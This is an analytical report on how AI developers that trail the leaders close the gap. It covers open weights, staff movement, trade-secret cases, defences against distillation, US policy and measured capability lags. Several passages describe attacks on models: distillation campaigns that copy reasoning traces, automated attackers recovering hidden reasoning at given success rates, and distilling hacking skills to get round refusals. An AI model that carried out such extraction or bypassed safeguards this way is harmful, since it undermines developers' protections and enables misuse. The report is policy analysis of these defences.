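Thinking Machines used an open-weight model in a more limited way. It pre-trained Inkling itself and used text generated by Kimi only to begin the fine-tuning. Sequoia Capital does not estimate how much this contributed, but stresses that Thinking Machines could legally learn from Kimi, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way.

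Released weights favour followers more clearly than papers do. A leader gains little from running a model weaker than its own, while a developer further behind may save months of training. But a downloaded model doesn't improve by itself, so if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, products already built on them would keep working but gradually fall behind.

### Why leaders can gain more from the same paper

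Leaders copy followers too, and OpenAI can use the innovations DeepSeek publishes without publishing its own. A leader also has more compute for testing published ideas, so it can try more of them and check whether they still work in a large model.

The idea itself may also be worth more to a larger developer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They defined the gain from a new method as f(C), where

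training with the new method on C / f(C) compute matches training with the old method on C compute.

If f(C) is 2 at every scale, the new method halves the compute that any developer needs. If f(C) rises with C, developers with more compute gain more.

The researchers removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most made less than a twofold difference. The total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold, even including other researchers' estimates for improvements that these experiments did not test.

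Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then extended these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023.

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
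| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The first two gains grow with scale and account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Researchers had published both improvements openly, but developers with the most compute gained the most from them.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so a small error in the measured trend could greatly change the estimate for 2023. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning LSTMs at large scale, which may exaggerate the Transformer's advantage. The study covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, so it leaves out the RL methods behind reasoning models.

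*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the idea in a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the available algorithms. Suppose the leader has a T of 10, the follower has a T of 1, and A is 1 for both, so their capabilities are 10 and 1. If someone publishes an advance that raises A to 10, the leader's capability rises to 100 and the follower's stays at 1, because the follower lacks the compute to use the better algorithm. Real advances usually help small developers somewhat, but the formula shows how publishing an idea can widen the capability gap.

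A follower may also fail to recognise such an idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in small trials and might even make a small model worse. A developer that can afford only small trials could reject a published method that a leader would find very useful.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were increasing their compute and looking for ways to use it. Followers with less compute have reason to look for different improvements. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes them to try riskier ideas for saving it, while leaders may avoid such risks because their training runs are very expensive. But it notes that the most important advances, including Transformer-based language models and reasoning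 models, have come from developers with plenty of compute.

An advance that favours large scale does not necessarily increase the lag. Once both developers use the same algorithm, the follower reaches the leader's present capability when its compute reaches the leader's present level. In the example above, the wait is the same before and after the advance because the follower needs a T of 10 to match the leader in both cases. But during that wait, the follower has a hundredth of the leader's capability instead of a tenth.

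## Staff who move and know-how passed on informally

A researcher who leaves an AI developer takes along knowledge that appears in neither its papers nor its models' answers. Toner told the Senate committee that an algorithmic secret may take only a sentence or two to state, and that researchers often carry such secrets between companies and even countries when they change jobs. A recruit who tells a new employer that a promising method stopped helping in large models can save it months of trials.

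Tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down, takes much longer to pass on. Someone who has helped run pre-training on tens of thousands of chips has seen what a healthy run looks like. They may recognise which irregularities will pass and which will ruin the model, and know how to organise the work so that a fault at night doesn't delay the run by a week.

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute for work other than the final training runs of released models. If one recruit let a follower with a programme of that size skip 1% of that work, the follower would save $45 million. This helps explain why companies bid so much for a few researchers, although a high salary uses up part of the saving.

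### The laser that nobody could build from papers

In the late 1960s, many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by running them at higher pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory succeeded in 1968 with a design later known as the TEA laser, but kept it secret until 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

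In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Collins traced how the laser design reached seven British laboratories. He interviewed the builders there and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved. Four of the 12 transfers he mapped involved somebody moving for a long period.

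In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains one reason the written instructions failed. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire from it to the top electrode too long, and the wire's inductance stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

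The experts often didn't know which details mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. A second laboratory couldn't do this. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000. According to his 1985 book *Changing Order*, nobody built a working laser with help from a middleman who hadn't built one himself.

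Seven laboratories and one device are limited evidence about AI, where much of the know-how is code that a recipient can run without fully understanding it. RoseTTAFold's developers also showed that an experienced team can get close to the original result with only a brief outline, and Collins accepts that a laboratory might reinvent a device without instructions. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser.

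A large training run is probably more like the laser than a published algorithm is. It depends on many settings that affect one another, and the people who chose them may not know which ones were essential. A follower that hires someone who has worked on such a run can get help with its own failed runs that it couldn't get from a paper.

### Why engineers help their rivals

Researchers also exchange know-how without changing jobs. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied this among American steel minimills, which melt scrap to make new steel. Managers at ten of the 11 firms he studied said their firms routinely traded know-how they considered proprietary, sometimes with direct competitors. Some firms had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up its equipment. The only firm that refused to trade was Quanex, which von Hippel had included because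 others in the industry described it as an exception.

An engineer with a problem would phone someone at another firm who was likely to know the answer. That person would help if the information was useful but not vital, and if the caller seemed likely to return the favour. Nobody kept an exact count of favours, but a manager at one firm said that how much it shared depended on what the other side knew, and another firm let in only visitors whose own plants it could visit.

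Von Hippel explains the exchange with a simple model of two firms that each have one piece of know-how the other lacks. Each piece is worth R to a firm if its rival also has it, and R + ΔR if its rival doesn't. If both firms share, each earns 2R. If neither shares, each earns R + ΔR. If only one shares, it earns R and the other earns 2R + ΔR.

The table sets R at 10 and compares two values of ΔR.

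| What the firms do | ΔR = 4 | ΔR = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 20 each | 20 each |
| Neither shares | 14 each | 25 each |
| Only one shares | 10 for the sharer, 24 for the other | 10 for the sharer, 35 for the other |

In a single exchange, a firm earns more by keeping its secret, whatever its rival does. But firms that expect to deal with each other repeatedly do better by sharing when R is greater than ΔR, as in the middle column, and by keeping their secrets when ΔR is greater. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally shared freely, stopped when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract, and started again after the government awarded it.

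If the model holds for AI, researchers at rival companies would readily help each other with faulty chips or awkward software, but say little about a training method that could put their employer months ahead. Reciprocity also favours developers already close to the frontier, because a weak follower has little to offer in return. Epoch AI lists gossip among researchers as one way insights spread, but doesn't estimate how much it contributes.

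The model treats each firm as a single decision-maker, but individual engineers decide what to say. They may want to impress a future employer or misjudge how much a secret is worth. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because only it could roll a particular shape. Minimills spent about $284 in total to make a ton of ordinary wire rod. The minimill lost its advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

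Mansfield found that rivals learned about new products within about a year, and he thought this might be uncompensated leakage. Von Hippel suggests that some of it may have been trade, in which the innovator got something useful back. If so, informal exchange would narrow a lead less than a one-way leak would, and would do less to discourage the leader from investing in research.

Scientists building the TEA laser welcomed visitors and answered questions, but often volunteered nothing more. One said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The most helpful British laboratory was the one furthest ahead, which Collins thinks had the least to fear from the others. A leading AI developer has more to lose than that laboratory did, because its customers could switch to a competitor it had helped.

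### What the law lets people take with them

A non-compete clause bars employees from working for a rival for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since the nineteenth century, so a researcher there can leave one AI developer and immediately join another. English courts will enforce a clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests. In 2025, the press reported that Google DeepMind was using non-compete clauses in Britain to keep some researchers from joining competitors for up to a year while continuing to pay them.

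A specific secret can lose its value during a one-year non-compete, as it can during DeepMind's six-month embargo on papers. Practical skill in running large experiments should stay useful for longer, so non-competes protect specific secrets better than they protect tacit knowledge.

Trade secret law restricts what people may take or disclose, wherever they go to work. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI under this law in 2025, accusing it of hiring away xAI employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code.

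In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. She wrote that xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Two employees had transferred source code to their personal devices, but she saw no indication that OpenAI had told or encouraged them to, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*.

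Lin dismissed the amended complaint in June, this time without allowing another attempt. Her order, quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026), describes asking candidates about their previous work as "a routine part of the hiring process" that didn't in itself suggest OpenAI had persuaded anyone to reveal a secret. xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees.

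If the ruling survives the appeal, a developer that loses staff will have trouble suing their new employer unless it can connect that employer to the taking of secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, also raises the difficulty of proving that OpenAI used a stolen secret, an issue the court never reached. A finished model's weights don't record which ideas went into its training. A developer may have a stronger case against the person who took the files, and xAI separately sued one of its former engineers.

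Criminal cases are also easier to prove when someone has copied files. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the later of two indictments put the number at more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train a model. While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that planned to build similar systems. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

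In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because he found insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions remained, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

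The files were probably worth more to Ding than to an outsider, because he had worked on Google's computing infrastructure. His convictions establish that he stole trade secrets but don't show how much the files would have reduced Zhisuan's costs.

### Which way people move

A leader can use its money and compute to attract researchers from followers. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Epoch AI guesses that the higher pay is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

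Within the West, staff move both to and from the leading developers. Epoch AI notes that some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller developers such as France's Mistral, while others leave developers with little compute for those with more. Academics who join AI companies are a particularly clear example of movement toward more compute. The eight people who left xAI for OpenAI also show that a leading developer can gain staff from a competitor trying to catch up.

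Even a complete count of net flows would not settle whether movement helps leaders or followers, because employees who leave take know-how with them, which their old employer also keeps. Suppose a leader hires 50 researchers from a follower and loses five to it. The leader gains 45 researchers, but if the five know its main methods, the follower learns those methods too. Leakage depends on how many people leave and what they know, not on the net flow.

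Chinese developers seem to be at a disadvantage because American developers get the work of the Chinese researchers who stay in the United States, and fewer people return to China with tacit knowledge from the frontier. But even a few people returning could pass on secrets that take only a sentence to explain.

### Meta's hiring drive

Meta's hiring in 2025 is close to a natural experiment in what happens when a follower suddenly gains many experienced people. After releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, a model in the same family. In mid-2025, it hired researchers from leading developers for a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It released Muse Spark in April 2026 and has since released further versions. Shortly before Muse Spark's release, Epoch AI still considered the effect of the hiring an open question.

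Methods that recruits brought to Meta in mid-2025 were about nine months old when Muse Spark came out. Copying them could at best have brought Meta to roughly where the leaders' research had been nine months earlier. To get closer, Meta had to develop new methods with the recruits' help or learn about the leaders' later work in some other way.

Comparing Llama 4 and Muse Spark with the best models available at their respective releases, on the same version of a capability index, would show how Meta's position changed. But the change would reflect more than the hiring, since Meta was also buying a great deal of compute. The simple model used earlier for distillation can separate the two effects:

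lag = (log c − log e) / log g

Here c is the leader's compute divided by Meta's, and e is how much Meta achieves per unit of compute, relative to the leader. As before, g is the yearly growth factor of effective compute. The figures in the table are invented, with g set at 10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute divided by Meta's (c) | 2 | 1 |
| Meta's relative efficiency (e) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
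| Meta's lag | 9.3 months | 3.6 months |

In this example, the lag falls by 5.7 months, 3.6 from the extra compute and 2.1 from the higher efficiency. Crediting the recruits with the whole improvement would therefore overstate their effect nearly threefold. Even the 2.1 months might not all be due to them, because Meta could also have become more efficient by learning from DeepSeek's published work.

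If Meta had fallen further behind, this wouldn't prove that the recruits lacked useful knowledge either, because new teams take time to work well together and the leaders might have sped up. Meta's results would also be a poor guide to how a follower with little compute would do, since its recruits couldn't run the very large experiments they were used to.

### How many people know a secret

A developer can reduce the risk of a leak by telling fewer people about a discovery. If n people know a secret and each has a probability p of joining a given rival within a certain period, the chance that at least one of them does so is

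1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent 2% chance of joining the rival within a year. If ten people know it, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them does so. If 100 people know it, the chance is 87%. Over three months, when each person's chance is 0.5%, those figures fall to 5% and 39%. Keeping a team small could therefore protect a discovery long enough to matter when followers are only a few months behind.

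The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to leave, but colleagues often leave together. This makes leaks less frequent but more serious, because a group can carry more knowledge than one person. The formula also counts only people who change jobs, but even a secret known to a few researchers can leak if an intruder reads their messages. Toner notes that in 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company developed its technology.

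Dividing work between teams should protect tacit knowledge particularly well, since a person who worked on only one part of a training run can't teach a rival how to do the rest. The rival would have to hire from several teams or recruit someone senior who had overseen the whole run. One person who worked on the TEA laser thought the crucial part was "how you get the things all integrated together". A developer can't easily hide knowledge of how the parts fit together from the people who run its largest projects, and they are the people its rivals most want to hire.

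## What leaders do to make copying harder, and what it costs them

A leader has some control over the imitation cost ratio. It can raise followers' costs by hiding part of what its model writes, turning away suspicious customers or keeping its best model off the market. These measures also cost the leader money, and some annoy honest customers.

Leaders also defend these measures on safety grounds. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of someone who distils a model's hacking skills into another model, then uses the new model for attacks the original would have refused to help with. Anthropic makes the same argument.

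### Hiding the reasoning

R1's reasoning traces helped student models far more than ChatGPT's finished answers had, so leaders guard traces especially closely. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw traces since o1. Anthropic has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training another model. With Fable 5.1 it also introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new accounts that connect their own software to Claude from changing earlier parts of a conversation.

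Customers who see only a summary find it harder to tell why an answer is wrong. Anthropic warns that preserved thinking may also require honest developers to adjust software that rewrites earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation.

OpenAI had automated attackers try to recover its models' hidden reasoning. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. This was OpenAI's own test, and real copiers may think of methods its attackers didn't try. Followers can also still learn from the answers, code and summaries, which customers need to see.

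### Refusing, checking and charging customers

Anthropic looks for signs that accounts belong to a network reselling access to Claude, and tries to trace the whole network to one organisation instead of banning accounts one by one. It also uses classifiers, programs that judge whether a request is part of an attempt to copy the model. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts and says the classifiers' false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

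Even a rate that low can affect many people. If it applies to individual requests, then at 0.1% the classifiers would block 10,000 of every 10 million legitimate ones. If one request in 1,000 came from a distiller and the classifiers caught all of those, about half of the blocked requests would still be legitimate.

When Anthropic suspects that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country such as China, it can require proof of identity. This makes a banned account more expensive to replace, but honest customers who are suspected must also hand over personal documents or lose access.

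Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its safeguards block, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports. Suppose an answered request costs p, the model answers a share a of a customer's requests, and a refused request costs a fraction r of the price of an answered one. The customer then pays, on average,

cost per answer = p × (1 + r × (1 − a) / a)

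If r is 0.2 and the model answers only a tenth of a distiller's requests, each answer costs the distiller 2.8 times the normal price. An honest customer who gets answers to 99.9% of requests pays 0.02% more. The charge falls almost entirely on distillers, but it may not deter a large company. At 2.8 times the price, the text that Alibaba allegedly collected would have cost $84 million instead of $30 million, which is still little compared with the cost of frontier development.

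A developer also sees only the requests sent to its own service. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' text with the model's developer. Cloud companies have less reason than developers to look for distillers, because they profit from offering many developers' models and don't need any particular model to stay ahead.

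Strong defences may lead distillers to copy other models instead. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. The difficulty of copying therefore depends partly on the least protected model that is good enough to learn from. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked other American developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences.

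### Making the text teach less

A developer could instead keep answering a suspected copier but alter the answers so that a student model learns less from them. Savani and colleagues proposed such a method in 2025. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Anthropic is developing countermeasures with the same aim.

Because customers and copiers receive the same text, an alteration large enough to spoil a copier's training data may also make the answer less clear or less accurate for paying customers. The developer could alter only the answers it sends to suspected copiers, but it will sometimes suspect the wrong people. It also has reason to keep its alterations secret, since a copier who could recognise the altered answers would discard them.

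In June 2026 Anthropic apologised after customers reacted badly to safeguards it had built into Fable 5 without telling them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Its statement said that visible safeguards take longer to get right because people can probe them, and that hidden ones could be targeted more narrowly and let it release the model sooner (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic now considers that "the wrong tradeoff" and says users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why.

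### What the defences have achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) estimates that the company's new methods have cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by a factor of about 10 to 100. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own monitoring, which can miss copiers who have learned to avoid detection. Anthropic doubts that the effect will last.

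Even a fall of 99% may leave followers with a useful amount of text. Alibaba's exchanges came to about 1.5 trillion tokens on the assumptions used earlier, so a 90% fall would leave 150 billion and a 99% fall would leave 15 billion. DeepSeek's training set for the models it distilled from R1 held about 4.3 billion tokens by its own figures, or 6.4 billion by an Epoch AI estimate that CNAS cites, and the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 held 20 billion. If followers were collecting far more than they could use, losing the first 90% may have done them little harm. The defences would hurt more if followers needed fresh traces on many difficult tasks, as a developer close to the frontier probably does.

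The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up about 5–7% of its revenue through these measures. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that would be $1–1.4 billion. Clubic puts the loss at several trillion tokens of paid traffic, but five trillion tokens would bring in only $100 million at $20 per million. The percentage may therefore cover a longer period or include honest customers who leave. Either way, the loss is many times larger than what followers would save by buying the text, so the defences make commercial sense only if the text is worth much more to followers than they pay for it.

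A Just Security article argues that private defences are probably not enough. A company caught distilling loses some accounts but can open others, and it faces no serious legal or commercial penalty, so it has good reason to try again.

### Selling the model or withholding it

A leader could avoid most of this by not selling its best model. Anthropic says all the campaigns it found between February and September 2026 targeted models on general sale. It saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Anthropic can report only the attempts it notices, but a small group of known customers is much easier to watch than the general public.

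But the leader needs customers, whose payments and use of the product help it build its next models. Withholding a model from sale therefore hinders the leader's own research as well as the copier's training.

The simple model of lag used for distillation shows when withholding would help. As before, k is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, s is the saving from distillation, and g is the yearly growth factor of effective compute. Suppose that protecting the model costs the leader a fraction f of its compute, because it has less income to spend. The lag is then

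lag = log (k × (1 − f) / s) / log g

If protection lowers the follower's saving from s₀ to s₁, the lag becomes longer when

1 − f > s₁ / s₀

The figures in the table are invented, with k and g both set at 10.

| Leader's policy | Compute lost (f) | Saving from distillation (s) | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell without defences | 0 | 3 | 6.3 months |
| Sell with defences | 6% | 2 | 8.1 months |
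| Withhold, with investors replacing much of the income | 50% | 1 | 8.4 months |
| Withhold, with little outside money | 80% | 1 | 3.6 months |

Defences that reduce the leader's compute by 6% are worthwhile in this model if they reduce the follower's saving by more than 6%. If distillation would have tripled the value of the follower's compute, withholding the model completely lengthens the lag only if it reduces the leader's compute by less than two-thirds. A longer lag isn't necessarily good for the leader. In the third row, the leader is further ahead than if it had sold without defences, but its own models would be worse because it has half the compute.

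The calculation also assumes that followers have no other model to copy. If the leader stops selling its model while a second American developer sells one nearly as good, followers can distil that one, and the leader's former customers can buy it. The leader then loses income and gains little protection. Each developer therefore has reason to keep selling, even if all of them would prefer that nobody sold to distillers.

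Many leaders will probably compromise by selling one model widely while keeping a stronger one for selected customers or their own research. Followers can then copy only up to the level of the public model. If the leader releases a model as good as the private one six months later, distillers can't start copying at that level until then. Meanwhile, the leader gives up the higher price it could have charged for the stronger model.

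### What the law protects

The leaders' simplest protection is the ban on distillation in their terms of service. Anthropic says the developers it accused in February also broke its rules on where customers may use Claude. But it is hard to collect damages from a foreign company that bought access through resellers under false names.

Other legal claims are less certain. *License to Distill*, an analysis on the website of the investment firm Variant, notes that copyright protects works of human authorship, and a model's answers may not qualify. American law also forbids getting around technical measures that protect copyrighted works, but a claim under that rule still requires a copyrighted work.

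According to Just Security, it is an open question whether outputs collected on a large scale can count as trade secrets, and a law against unauthorised computer access may fit better because distillers allegedly used false credentials to get past the developers' restrictions. American prosecutors would still have trouble enforcing charges against people in China.

### What the American government has done

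On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum NSTM-4. According to CNAS, the office found that foreign organisations, mostly in China, were distilling American frontier models in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. It outlined plans to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the distillers accountable. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the executive branch had still not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation.

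The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign distillers. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the bill's supporters may have to start again under new committee leaders.

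In October, two members of the House introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would give a federal standards agency 180 days to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them. The bill went to the House science committee (Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026). One sponsor argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). That argument is close to Arrow's about cheap imitation.

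Other proposals would take customers away from followers instead of making copying harder. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or software built on those models. A section of the Senate's proposed defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using many Chinese models and models distilled from them. Both were proposals as of mid-October, according to Zhou. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two House committee chairmen called in November for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure.

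The threatened sanctions would go further. Just Security recommends first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. If distillation continued, the government could stop American cloud companies from renting the three developers computing power for training, and finally bar them from most business with the United States. According to Zhou, by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the list over distillation. Hansen was still calling for such action a month later.

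Z.ai's record gives some reason to doubt that the Entity List alone would be enough to stop copying. The United States put the company on the list in January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic still attributed millions of exchanges to it in the summer of 2026. A listing specifically for distillation, with a promise to lift it if the copying stopped, might work better. But China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, which the United States can't easily replace.

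Government action may also seem less urgent if companies' own defences work. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, suggested this after Anthropic published its October figures.

### Objections to cutting followers off

Distillation is an ordinary research method, and Anthropic itself calls it "widely used and legitimate". CNAS lists authorised uses, including OpenAI's tools for business customers to make their own smaller models. The dispute is over permission and deception. Fortune (2026) describes it as a debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Using stolen credit cards is plainly fraud. It is less clear what a university group does wrong, beyond breaching a contract, if it pays for a model's answers under its own name and openly trains another model on them. Rules that treated all unauthorised distillation as theft would apply to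 that group too.

The charge of hypocrisy is harder for leaders to answer, because they trained their own models on other people's writing from the internet. The Hindustan Times article reports that, for this reason, few Chinese researchers see anything ethically wrong in training on American models. The charge doesn't excuse opening accounts under false names, and a customer who has accepted a developer's terms has made a promise that a company collecting public web pages may not have made. But it does weaken any claim that training on somebody else's text is wrong in itself. A leader will also find it awkward to ask courts to stop others from training on its models' output when it wants courts to let it train on other people's writing.

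Preventing distillation could also harm the leaders. Zhang Yiming expects distillation to keep followers behind the frontier, but a developer that loses access to Claude has to build the data industry and RL environments that it had avoided paying for, which would raise its costs at first. Once the developer had built these, the leader could no longer slow it down by closing accounts, and the developer would be better prepared to find its own methods.

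The Hindustan Times article adds that followers' dependence on leaders could make AI easier to regulate. The American government has been reluctant to slow its developers down in case China overtakes them. If Chinese progress depends largely on copying American models, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, reducing that risk. The argument depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying, which Toner and Kyle Chan both think others exaggerate. To the extent that the argument holds, effective defences against distillation would make a slowdown riskier for the United States.

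## How far followers trail, and what copying leaves them to pay for

Independent tests in 2026 put the best followers roughly three to eight months behind the leaders. Most of these followers had far less computing power, and copying is one of several things that may have let them stay so close.

### Measured lags

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Their scores were 8 points lower on average, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

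Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. This average covers a different period from the one for open models, and many of the best open models are Chinese, so comparing the two averages doesn't show that open models are now closer to the frontier than Chinese ones.

The lag also depends on the skill. Since 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models can hack computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models in two ways. In one comparison, on 70 short tasks from novice to expert level, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

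AISI also had models attack simulated networks without human help. One attack, on a corporate network of about 20 machines, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

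The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers mathematics, science and software as well as hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal project by yaroslavvb (2026), instead used an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 therefore has at least five measured lags.

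| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, calculated by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |

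Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cybersecurity, and found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before.

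In late November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months. It gave no method for that figure and seems to have treated Barry's result as a measure of general ability.

A follower's measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Suppose a follower releases a model that matches what the leader had four months earlier. If it releases nothing better over the next three months, its lag grows to seven months. AISI and CAISI compare release dates, so they measure the lag when it is smallest.

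A follower's ranking can also fall quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index soon after its release in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Four American companies had released stronger models in the meantime.

These measurements show different trends. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open models rose from three months to four. AISI measured a lag in hacking of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and found that it had since narrowed.

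Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leader opens a new era with an advance such as reasoning, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. The researchers identify three eras so far and find that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved with each new era.

With three eras, there are only two comparisons between consecutive eras. The first closed model of an era is also easier to match than the current leader. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in January 2025, but OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month earlier. Catch-up times measured against an era's first model could keep halving while the lag behind the current leader stayed the same.

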